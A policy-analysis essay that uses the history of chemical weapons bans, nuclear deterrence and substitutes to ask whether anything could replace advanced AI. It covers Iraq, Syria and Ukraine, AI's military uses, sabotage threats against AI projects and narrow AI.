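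Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose that, without any threat, the chance of a gas attack in some crisis is 10 percent, and the chance that a president would answer it with nuclear weapons is 1 percent. The overall chance of nuclear use is then 0.1 percent. Now suppose that a firm threat halves the chance of a gas attack to 5 percent but raises the chance of a nuclear reply to 20 percent. The overall chance of nuclear use rises tenfold, to 1 percent. To keep it at 0.1 percent, the threat would have to cut the chance of a gas attack to 0.5 percent.

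Sagan's main historical example is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 President John F. Kennedy warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned in October that they were there, he felt his warning obliged him to act. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he told his advisers. The example supports only part of the argument, however, because the warning pushed Kennedy to act but left him free to choose how, and he chose a blockade over an air strike. A vague nuclear threat might also push a leader to act while leaving the choice of response open.

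Sagan also thinks that nuclear threats could cause gas attacks by accident. In April 1990 Saddam told visiting American senators that his missile and air base commanders were to fire chemical weapons at Israel if an Iraqi city suffered an atomic attack and no orders came. He probably gave this authority to far fewer officers than he claimed. But on 28 January 1991 American aircraft hit an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments asked Washington whether it had been nuclear. An Iraqi officer with chemical warheads and those orders could have mistaken it for a nuclear attack and fired.

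### The case for ambiguity

Supporters of ambiguity argue that because the United States has given up gas, nuclear weapons are the only threat it has left that is frightening enough to be sure of deterring a ruthless government. They think it would be foolish to tell such a government in advance that it is safe from nuclear attack. William Cohen, the defence secretary, said in 1998 that ambiguity kept potential adversaries unsure of the American response. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, similarly says that if the United States promised never to use nuclear weapons first, enemies would know they could use gas on American troops without any nuclear risk.

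Sagan would instead promise "certain, swift, and devastating" conventional retaliation. He concedes that this would sacrifice some deterrence, but he expects that an enemy planning to kill thousands of people would fear a nuclear reply whatever Washington had said. He thinks smaller attacks would not justify one.

The Iraqi records partly support both sides. Aziz's fear in November 1990 supports Sagan's view that the arsenal deters without a threat from the White House. However, a speech drafted for Saddam in August 1990 discussed an American's remarks that the United States would not rule out tactical nuclear weapons if Iraq used gas. The draft called him "Samuel Nan", probably meaning Senator Sam Nunn. Informal talk in Washington of nuclear retaliation was therefore reaching Baghdad, and it may have helped deter gas attacks.

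Large governments find it hard to stay ambiguous about when they would use nuclear weapons. In 1996 Harold Smith, a Pentagon official, said that a nuclear bomb would be "the nuclear weapon of choice" for destroying a suspected Libyan gas plant under a mountain at Tarhunah. Pentagon spokesmen then had to say that nobody was considering a nuclear attack on the plant. Two years later General Eugene Habiger, who commanded the American nuclear forces, told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" if rogue states used weapons of mass destruction. Panofsky, in *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'*, found that official statements on the question ranged from "will use" to "will not use".

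Threatening nuclear retaliation for gas attacks also conflicted with earlier promises. In 1978 and again in 1995, the United States had pledged not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty unless they attacked together with a nuclear power, and it made no exception for gas. Critics added that if the country with the strongest conventional forces needed nuclear weapons to deter gas, weaker countries near a gas-armed enemy could say they needed them even more. If nuclear weapons are what allows a state to live without gas, as the redundancy argument holds, then a state that gives up gas has a reason to want nuclear weapons.

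### What presidents have promised since 2002

Each American administration from 2002 to 2022 set out its nuclear policy in a posture review.

| Review | Nuclear weapons and chemical attack |
|---|---|
| 2002, George W. Bush | Nuclear weapons help deter "a wide range of threats", including weapons of mass destruction in general |
| 2010, Obama | No nuclear use against non-nuclear states that keep their non-proliferation commitments, even if they use gas; for other states, a "narrow range" of cases remains |
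| 2018, Trump | Keeps the 2010 promise but reserves the right to change it; says nuclear use could follow "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" |
| 2022, Biden | Keeps the promise; nuclear weapons also deter a "narrow range" of other attacks with strategic effects |

(The first review is sometimes dated 2001, as in Sagan's *The Case for No First Use*, because the administration finished it that December.)

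The biggest change came in 2010, when the Obama administration said that a country covered by its promise would face a "devastating conventional military response" if it used chemical or biological weapons against the United States or its allies. The administration reserved the right to reconsider the promise if biological weapons became more dangerous, but made no such reservation about chemical weapons. So it thought conventional forces could deter most gas attacks, but was less sure they could deter biological ones. This view is very different from the idea that nuclear weapons replaced gas as the deterrent to gas attacks.

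The later reviews moved back towards ambiguity. A gas attack that killed thousands of people in an American city could presumably count as a strategic attack, while shelling a few battalions with gas probably would not. The 2010 promise also never covered Russia, China or North Korea, so the policy has stayed vague for the countries most likely to use gas against American troops. Sagan was still calling for an end to calculated ambiguity in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (2023).

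In 2026 the Pentagon carried out a less formal "nuclear strategy review". Elbridge Colby, the official in charge, reportedly wanted more "credible" options for using tactical nuclear weapons in a regional war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), which opposed the idea. In November two senators urged the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to drop the plans (Wilkins, *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). More tactical options could make a threat to answer gas with nuclear weapons more believable. By the same logic they would worsen the commitment trap, since a president with a small nuclear weapon available would find it harder to explain why he had not carried out the threat.

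### Syria: 2013, 2017 and 2018

In August 2012 President Barack Obama said that the movement or use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a "red line". A year later Syrian government forces fired rockets filled with sarin into the Damascus suburbs of Ghouta. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred to more than 1,400.

Obama prepared air strikes, then asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give. His secretary of state, John Kerry, described the planned attack as "unbelievably small". Yet the threat was enough to get Assad to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by mid-2014 Syria had shipped out about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Buch and Sagan warned at the time that Assad might keep a last cache as insurance, and he did keep some weapons.

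On 4 April 2017 a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people. Three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it said the aircraft had come from. In April 2018 a Syrian helicopter dropped two cylinders of chlorine on Douma. OPCW investigators later found that the gas had killed 43 people. The United States, Britain and France responded by firing 105 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. All three countries had nuclear weapons, and none seems to have considered using them.

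The American assurance of 2010 did not clearly protect Syria from a nuclear response, because the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had found the country in breach of its nuclear commitments in 2011. But a nuclear response would have killed far more Syrians than the gas had, and Russian troops were in the country from 2015. Carnegie Council's *Rejecting the Threat of a Nuclear Response to Chemical Weapons Attack* makes the general objection that such a response would be grossly disproportionate.

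Conventional threats and strikes had mixed results. The 2013 threat led Syria to give up most of its stockpile, but Assad's forces were dropping chlorine by the following spring. The 2017 strike did not prevent the gas attack on Douma a year later. After the larger strike of 2018, reports of gas attacks became rare, although by then the government was winning the war and had less need of gas.

Obama's experience also shows that a president can escape the commitment trap, at least when he has a diplomatic alternative as good as Obama's. His red line pushed him towards a strike he did not much want, but in the end he accepted criticism for not carrying it out.

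### Poison from a nuclear power

Britain has nuclear weapons and belongs to a nuclear alliance, but this did not prevent the novichok attack in Salisbury in March 2018. The British government blamed Russia and expelled 23 of its diplomats, and more than 20 allied countries expelled more. A nuclear threat would have been absurdly disproportionate to an attempted murder. Bernstein, Anderson and colleagues (2020) point out in *Weapons of Mass Destruction, Strategic Deterrence, and Great Power Competition* that chemical attacks can be hard to attribute, which makes them suitable for operations short of open war.

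Toxic chemicals have been used on a much larger scale in Ukraine. When Russia invaded in 2022, President Joe Biden warned of a "severe price" if it used chemical weapons. In Brussels that March, he said their use would bring "a response in kind". In half a century of debate about retaliation, that phrase had meant answering chemical weapons with chemical weapons, and his national security adviser had to explain the next day that the United States would not use them under any circumstances.

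In May 2024 the State Department said that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and tear gas as a weapon, which the Convention forbids. In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW confirmed that samples from Ukrainian front-line positions contained CS, a tear gas, but it had no mandate to say who had used the gas. In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russia was using such chemicals more and more. By then Ukraine had counted about 9,000 attacks, and the Dutch defence minister directly linked at least three deaths to them. Russia denies the accusations and makes similar ones against Ukraine.

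The low number of direct deaths understates the grenades' effect. Russian drones drop them into trenches and dugouts to drive soldiers into the open, where shells and other drones can kill them. American troops used tear gas in much the same way in Vietnam. Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal but still found chemicals useful for clearing trenches.

Western governments responded mainly with sanctions. Ukraine is not in NATO, and a nuclear threat against Russia over tear gas would not have been credible and would have been extremely dangerous. Fear of a stronger Western response may have kept Russia from using nerve agents on the battlefield. Russian commanders may also have thought nerve agents would add little to what drones and artillery could do.

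### Which attacks can nuclear weapons deter?

Nuclear weapons plausibly deter a large, open gas attack on the troops or cities of a nuclear power or its close ally. No state is known to have made such an attack since 1945. This is weaker evidence of deterrence than it seems, because few states have had both the means and a reason to try, and good protective equipment would have reduced the gain. Still, the Iraqi records show that at least one government that had gas, and had used it before, feared nuclear retaliation. They also suggest that the threat is less effective against a leader who expects to lose power anyway, because he has much less to fear from retaliation. Saddam was keeping his gas for that situation.

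Nuclear weapons do not seem to deter a government from gassing its own people or a country without a nuclear protector. They do little to deter poisonings that a government can deny or the use of tear gas in trenches, and they are least useful when the attacker also has nuclear weapons.

An American gas stockpile would probably not have prevented these attacks. Both superpowers had enormous amounts of gas in the 1980s, yet Iraq still gassed Iranians. Nobody would have expected the United States to fire sarin at Damascus on behalf of Syrian civilians, or to gas Russian troops for what they had done in Ukraine. Most of the gas attacks that nuclear weapons failed to deter were therefore of a kind that gas had not deterred either.

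## What would a substitute for advanced AI have to do?

No single thing replaced gas, because the possible substitutes varied from job to job. Whether anything could replace advanced AI likewise depends on what governments want it for. They have at least six jobs in mind: code-breaking and cyber operations, intelligence analysis, weapons design, command, scientific research and economic growth.

### The jobs

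The clearest result of 2026 is in code-breaking. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Human experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The model took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 to run, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialise in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Nobody had put HAWK into use, so the attack threatened no real system. But the same model could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software Anthropic tried it on, which is closer to what a military cyber unit would want.

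The public evidence on AI in intelligence analysis consists mostly of stated aims. In September 2026 the cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the United States, said that AI would do tasks that take days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Outsiders can do little to check this forecast.

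There is even less evidence on weapons design, and the nearest example is about improving drones. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a working paper on why competitors fail to cooperate, reports that Ukraine's defence ministry opened its battlefield data in March 2026 to partners who train AI models, hoping to make drones more autonomous. Dasdan cites an account that about nine in ten strikes by exploding drones fail because of jamming or because the target is out of radio range. A drone that can steer itself to the target doesn't need a radio signal.

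Commanders want AI to help them decide faster. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American programme that uses AI to organise and analyse information from all the armed services. The Pentagon also plans to connect the programme to the nuclear command system. In 2025 the GAO recommended that the Pentagon develop a way to measure the programme's progress, so it is hard to know how much it has helped.

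Anthropic announced in July 2026 that its Claude Fable 5 model had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials that had been open since 1939. Pure mathematics needs no laboratory, and scientific fields that depend on slow experiments may gain less from AI at first.

Producing economic growth is the broadest job and the hardest to connect to a single result. The attack on HAWK is a small example of what governments hope for, since AI found it with $100,000 of computing after two years of expert review had missed it. If AI did the same for ordinary professional work, national incomes could rise a great deal, but one success in cryptography is far from enough to show that this would happen.

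### Why breadth matters

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine, electricity and the computer. Such a technology keeps improving, has many different uses across industries, and becomes more valuable as people redesign other things around it. Screws are everywhere, but they don't qualify because they only fasten things together. Factories gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor, and the large gains came only after they gave each machine its own motor. AI's effect on growth could be slow to appear for the same reason.

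Electricity gave armed forces radio, searchlights, submarine propulsion and better control of their guns, and raised the output of the factories that supplied them. Using it cleverly in one area could not make up for a weak electrical industry. The Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but Ding and Dafoe calculate that Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. If AI has similar effects, a country that gives it up will need more than a replacement for one or two weapons.

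The more jobs a technology does, the more a state loses by giving it up. As an invented example, suppose gas had four jobs, each worth 10 units to a state, and substitutes could do 90 percent of each. The state would lose 4 units by giving up gas. If AI has forty such jobs and equally good substitutes, the state would lose 40 units by giving it up, or 200 if the substitutes could do only half of each job. For a ban to be worthwhile, the state would have to gain more than it lost, through safety from other countries' AI and from accidents with its own. It might, since AI may also be far more dangerous than gas, but the substitutes would still have to cover much more than substitutes for gas.

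How much a state would lose from a ban also depends on whether its rivals obey it. Faster command, for example, is valuable mainly because the enemy is slower. A ban can even make a job unnecessary without any substitute, as with the American gas that was kept to deter other countries from using theirs. But a government would still want to cure diseases and raise incomes even if its rivals obeyed the ban. The judgements in the last column of the table are rough.

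| Job | Who or what does it without advanced AI | Would a ban that rivals obeyed reduce the need? |
|---|---|---|
| Code-breaking and cyber operations | Mathematicians and hackers | Partly; states would still want each other's secrets |
| Intelligence analysis | Human analysts, who can read only a fraction of the material | Partly |
| Weapons design | Engineers and ordinary software | Largely |
| Command | Staff officers | Largely |
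| Scientific research | Scientists | Hardly |
| Economic growth | Education, machinery and ordinary software | Hardly |

The middle column shows that people did all these jobs before AI. They are the obvious fallback, but the human reviewers of HAWK did the job worse than the model.

Armies were practically the only customers for gas, but companies and voters would also have to go without AI. Fujimoto and Benz point out that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led that of nuclear weapons. A government that found a perfect military substitute would still face companies and voters who wanted AI for other reasons.

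Gas was one product of the chemical industry, and governments gave it up without giving up chemistry. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers members help with peaceful chemistry as a reason to join, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies*. Giving up AI would be more like giving up chemistry. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compare a pledge of "no AI" to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late 19th century. They think states could still agree to limit specific military uses of AI, as they did with exploding bullets. A substitute would then have to replace only the use being limited.

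### Two ways to go without

A state can do without something if another thing does the job better, or if another thing protects the state from the worst consequence of going without. A family can manage without a car if trains go everywhere they want to go. They can also manage, though less comfortably, if a neighbour will drive them to hospital in an emergency but not to the shops.

Nuclear weapons were better than gas for mass killing, but on the battlefield they offered protection at best. They could make the Soviet Union less likely to use an advantage in gas to conquer West Germany, but they could not force Soviet troops into protective suits, as gas could. In 1969 that protection was not enough to persuade American officials to give up gas.

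For AI, the two ways set very different standards. Something that did AI's jobs better would have to break codes, read intercepted messages, advise commanders and make scientific discoveries. Anything that could do all of this would probably be AI itself. It would also have to be safer than AI, or there would be little point in switching to it. In the redundancy argument, nuclear weapons replaced gas even though they are much more dangerous.

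Protection is an easier standard to meet. It would only have to prevent the worst consequence of going without advanced AI, which is presumably that a rival who kept it could conquer or coerce the country. The protection would have to last for as long as the country went without advanced AI, and work even against a rival with much better AI who might use it to attack the protection itself. Nuclear deterrence and threats of sabotage are candidates for this role, while narrower AI and shared access might do some of advanced AI's jobs.

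Even good protection would leave the country with slower growth and worse intelligence. Leaders might find these losses harder to accept than the risk of conquest, because they would feel the losses every year, while an invasion might never come. Some officials already consider delay too harmful. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said in 2026 that "we simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

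### Do bans depend on substitutes?

Crootof (2015) compared successful and failed bans on weapons ranging from crossbows to lasers and identified eight traits that make a ban more likely to succeed. One is that states can achieve the same military objective by other means. For example, armies could give up lasers that permanently blind people because lasers that temporarily dazzle them can also stop an enemy. American troops in Iraq used dazzlers in 2006 on drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints. Most of the failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and could do something that nothing else could at the time.

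This supports only a loose link between substitutes and bans. Crootof did not estimate how much each trait matters, and the traits often occur together. She also treats gas as an exception to the rule that states keep weapons that work, because gas had proved useful in many situations but the ban on it is one of the more effective ones.

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presents the ban on blinding lasers as a model for banning autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Crootof (2015) disagrees in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. She argues that autonomous weapons are uniquely effective where a person could not survive or react fast enough, and that only one of twelve relevant factors, pressure from civil society, favours a ban on them. Human Rights Watch had already argued that these weapons'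 unique qualities make a ban more pressing. Both could be right, since a weapon without a substitute may be especially important to ban but also especially hard to ban, and the same may be true of advanced AI.

Scharre and Lamberth give more weight to fear. They agree that states are reluctant to give up a weapon with a unique capability, but they think gas was still useful on the battlefield and that most states have refrained from using it because of the suffering it causes and the fear of retaliation in kind. If they are right, states that feared one another's AI enough might accept limits without a substitute. But nuclear states have kept their nuclear weapons, even though people fear them more than gas. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the weapons' unique effectiveness, so fear doesn't seem to be enough when a weapon is valuable and nothing else can do its job.

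Some advocates of an AI pause use the chemical precedent without relying on substitutes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model of law and inspection, and proposes restricting the computing power available for training AI so that dangerous systems become practically impossible to build. That could work even if states still wanted the systems, but governments would first have to agree to the restrictions, and a substitute is supposed to make that agreement more likely.

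Dasdan makes the most direct comparison, in the November 2026 revision of the paper. A table compares chemical and biological weapons, nuclear weapons and AI on eight dimensions, including how easily inspectors could verify a ban. Under "substitutes", Dasdan lists "Yes (conventional)" for chemical and biological weapons, "Partial" for nuclear weapons and "None" for AI.

Dasdan says these ratings are one author's judgement, and gives little argument for the last one. A single rating for AI also hides differences between its uses. The rating for gas agrees with much of the history, because the substitutes Dasdan has in mind are conventional weapons. So the comparison supports the general lesson that substitutes make a ban easier, but not the claim that nuclear weapons were the substitute for gas. Dasdan thinks the lack of substitutes is a smaller obstacle to an agreement on AI than the difficulty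 of restricting military AI without also restricting civilian AI, which would have a large economic cost.

### Is the order reversed?

A more basic objection is that the comparison is backwards. In the redundancy argument, gas was the older technology and a stronger one overtook it. AI is the newer technology and may overtake others. If so, AI corresponds to the bomb, and gas to whatever AI makes obsolete, which could include some of the codes and weapons states rely on today.

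This is a serious objection, particularly because AI is still improving fast. By the 1980s gas was a mature technology, and even the new binary shells delivered the same sarin as older shells. Anthropic writes that in one year, language models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. A substitute for today's AI might therefore be inadequate a year later.

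The history of gas suggests that a weapon can become dispensable without a stronger one coming along, contrary to what the objection assumes. Masks and suits greatly reduced what an army could gain by using gas. Some uses of AI may have similar countermeasures. The attack on HAWK halved its effective key size, so users could restore the original security by doubling the length of the keys, without using AI. Protective suits slow soldiers down, and longer keys would similarly remove much of what made HAWK attractive. Countermeasures like this could make AI less valuable for code-breaking even as it improves, but they would not make it less valuable to a country that wanted it for medical research or economic growth.

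If AI does correspond to nuclear weapons, the precedent is still somewhat encouraging. Crootof notes that states may regulate what they will not ban, as they did with nuclear weapons. Scharre and Lamberth add that Cold War nuclear arms treaties could work despite their complicated rules partly because only two governments had to agree. However, New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. An AI agreement that followed this model would limit the technology temporarily, and the states that had it would keep it.

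## Could nuclear deterrence, threats of sabotage, narrower AI or shared access replace it?

A country that gave up advanced AI would have most to fear from a rival that kept it. North Korea's experience suggests that a very weak country can resist a much stronger one. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic strength, but they have had little success in making it do anything it strongly objects to, in large part because it has nuclear weapons.

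### Nuclear deterrence

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in a March 2026 podcast interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which is willing to run the greater risk. They said governments will risk a great deal for their territory and their own survival, so a rival with much better AI might become far richer but still could not safely invade.

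*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers on competition to build AI that can match people at most kinds of work. In one of them, the political scientist James Fearon agrees that such AI would not end nuclear powers' ability to destroy each other. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the winner of the AI race cannot rule the world if deterrence remains intact, but that the danger is grave if it breaks down.

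Deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to devastate an attacker with nuclear weapons even after a surprise attack. An attacker could try to destroy all the weapons at once, cut the links that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the other side launches. People disagree about how much AI would help with each.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might help find them by combining faint evidence from sonar, from the disturbance a steel hull makes in the magnetic field, and from satellites that look for wakes. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) warns that a combination of new technologies could allow constant tracking of submarines, mobile missiles and bombers.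 *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how a country might do this with a large fleet of radar satellites, other satellites whose lasers can detect a submarine up to 200 metres down, and underwater drones to follow any submarines the satellites find.

Winter-Levy expects the submarines to keep evading detection. Their owners could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, and Russia and China could keep theirs in home waters, where they are easier to protect. The attacker would have to find every one, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

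But analysts have been too confident about this before. According to *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, the United States tracked submarines and mobile missiles much better during and after the Cold War than most analysts believed. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Even so, Winter-Levy says, the United States could never have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal in one strike.

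Mobile missiles look more vulnerable to AI. American satellites and aircraft probably collect more data than analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training a recognition system. But even a country without advanced AI could hide launchers in tunnels, hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks and drive the real ones faster.

Part of the attacker's difficulty is that small chances of failure add up across many targets. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and that an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 110 is 0.99¹¹⁰, or about one in three. With a 99.9 percent chance for each, it is about 90 percent. Nobody could rehearse such an attack, so a president would have to rely on untested estimates.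 Some American strategists would accept less than complete success, since losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and American policy has long aimed to limit damage in this way.

Missile defence might stop a few surviving missiles, but it has always been too expensive to stop many. In an example of Pimpale's, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the side with the missiles can afford to build more than the other side can stop. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper for the country that leads in AI, because so much of the price is engineering and paperwork. Interceptors might then cost $100,000, and missile defence would be economical.

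But in that example interceptors become a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold fall in their cost would only bring the two sides level. Pimpale's evidence also suggests a smaller saving. Research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending at two American rocket companies. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. To get to a tenth, AI would also have to make manufacturing much cheaper. Pimpale argues that it could, because engineering makes up most of the price of many components. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

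Command systems may be the weakest point, especially for a country without advanced AI, because an attacker could target their software. Governments can protect these systems with deep bunkers, separate networks and old equipment. British submarines carry a letter that may contain the prime minister's orders in case the country is destroyed. Pimpale also thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a warning system outright. But AI is already good at exploiting flaws in software, and an attacker may need only to delay the order to fire, which netting and dummy trucks would not prevent.

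Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident about what would happen if AI improved very fast. A rival can see thousands of new sensors in the ocean and respond to them, but it may not notice that the United States has found a better way to analyse pictures it already had. The rival's arsenal could then be vulnerable for a time without the rival knowing. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, describes a scenario in which automated military research puts one country decades ahead. That country would still have to overcome the strongest deterrent its rivals could build.

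Nuclear deterrence would probably keep protecting a country from invasion if AI improves gradually, but it might not if progress is sudden. Even if deterrence held, a rival could still steal the country's secrets, outcompete its industries and sabotage its networks. Fearon worries more that AI could help small groups make biological and chemical weapons or turn a society against itself, and a nuclear arsenal does little against either. Nuclear weapons were similarly a good answer to a large gas attack but a poor one to small gas attacks. Relying on them more would also be dangerous, because a government that fears for its arsenal may build more warheads or let junior officers decide when to fire.

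### Threats of sabotage

A country could threaten to stop a rival from building its most powerful AI, rather than try to survive that AI once it exists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The paper focuses on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

They think a country could reach superintelligence by having AI do all the research needed to build better AI. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, the country would get a decade of AI development in a year. It might then dominate everyone else or lose control of what it had built. Either outcome would threaten its rivals, giving them a reason to intervene first.

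Rivals could begin by spying on the developers' messages, then quietly spoil a training run, then openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb it. Large data centres are difficult to protect. Putting one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and it would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could check whether others were complying. Sabotage could enforce one. If it did, a country could do without superintelligence because its rivals would not have it either, much as the United States needed less poison gas when others gave up theirs.

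Critics doubt that the threats would work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A country that had already reached superintelligence could use it to prevent an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on how hard it is to know how far a rival has got. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, similarly says that an enforced halt depends on outsiders being able to detect a given level of progress and interrupt it in time.

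The threat of sabotage may also be too weak a deterrent. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that a country loses essentially the same thing by halting its programme as by having a rival wreck it. If so, it may as well carry on and hope to escape sabotage.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that success would be worth 100 units to the country and that sabotage would end the programme and do a further 10 units of damage. If sabotage succeeds with probability *p*, carrying on is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, which is negative only if *p* is greater than 100/110, or about 91 percent. The threat works better against a government that already fears losing control of its own project. If that fear reduced the value of success to 20 units, the threat would work at any probability above about 67 percent.

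In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the threats would be useful even if they did not stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They expect the final stage of automated research to take months or years, which would leave time to act. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. As an example, they note that nobody has tested how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response.

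Their best point is that any race for superintelligence would be dangerous, even if no country had a doctrine of sabotage. They suggest that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Agreed warnings and inspections could make such a war less likely. But it is still doubtful whether a government would bomb another nuclear power's data centres on uncertain intelligence.

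A country that had given up advanced AI would find sabotage even harder, because most sabotage short of bombing is hacking, which advanced AI is especially good at. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to keep using AI in their economies and armed forces rather than give it up, and to threaten only those that make a bid for dominance. At most, their proposal offers a way to keep countries from advancing AI beyond a certain level.

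Mazarr would rather the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI and make their own societies harder to damage. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single moment would give one side complete control. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience and ways to counter AI-enabled forces, whatever course the technology takes. Another RAND report finds that a country could lose the race to advanced AI and still pull ahead later if it copes better with the accidents and disruption that AI causes.

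Resilience of this kind resembles the masks and suits that made gas less useful. It would threaten nobody and would reduce what a rival could gain from AI. But Mazarr evidently does not think resilience is enough, since he also wants the United States to keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind.

### Narrower AI

Deterrence and sabotage wouldn't do the useful work that advanced AI could do. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that much of this work doesn't need the most dangerous kind of system. He thinks the danger comes from combining high intelligence, breadth across many tasks and the ability to act alone. He would limit computing power to prevent that combination, and let people keep building AI tools that lack at least one of these properties. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example,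 predicts the shapes of proteins very well and can do little else.

Narrow AI does best when someone can define the task in advance and supply plenty of examples, such as recognising missile launchers in satellite pictures or steering a drone to a target after it loses its radio signal. It could therefore do a good part of intelligence analysis and provide some of the most useful features of new weapons.

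In some battles, the number of weapons may matter more than the quality of their software. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* treats quantity against quality as one of four basic contests in war. ScienceBlog describes an example from the report in which 950 cheap drones defeat better ones, according to a mathematical model from the First World War. This is presumably Lanchester's square law, in which a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Under that law, 300 drones could match the 950 only if each were about ten times as good. The law assumes that every drone can attack every enemy drone, and a country with advanced AI might also build drones more cheaply. Still, enough drones with simple guidance software could offset much of the advantage of better AI.

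Narrow systems look much weaker at code-breaking and research. A general model found the attack on HAWK. To build a narrow tool that could find it, a cryptographer would probably have needed some idea of what weakness to look for, and the expert reviewers had missed it. Designing a whole weapon also requires many skills. Pimpale's forecast of cheap military hardware depends on AI doing electrical, mechanical and computer engineering, as well as the paperwork.

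Aguirre's supporters can answer that people would do the general part by choosing the problems and combining the results from different tools. This would be slower, but if rivals obeyed the same limit, the delay would matter less in military work than in medicine. The size of the loss is uncertain because nobody has tried to get as much as possible from narrow tools without using general ones.

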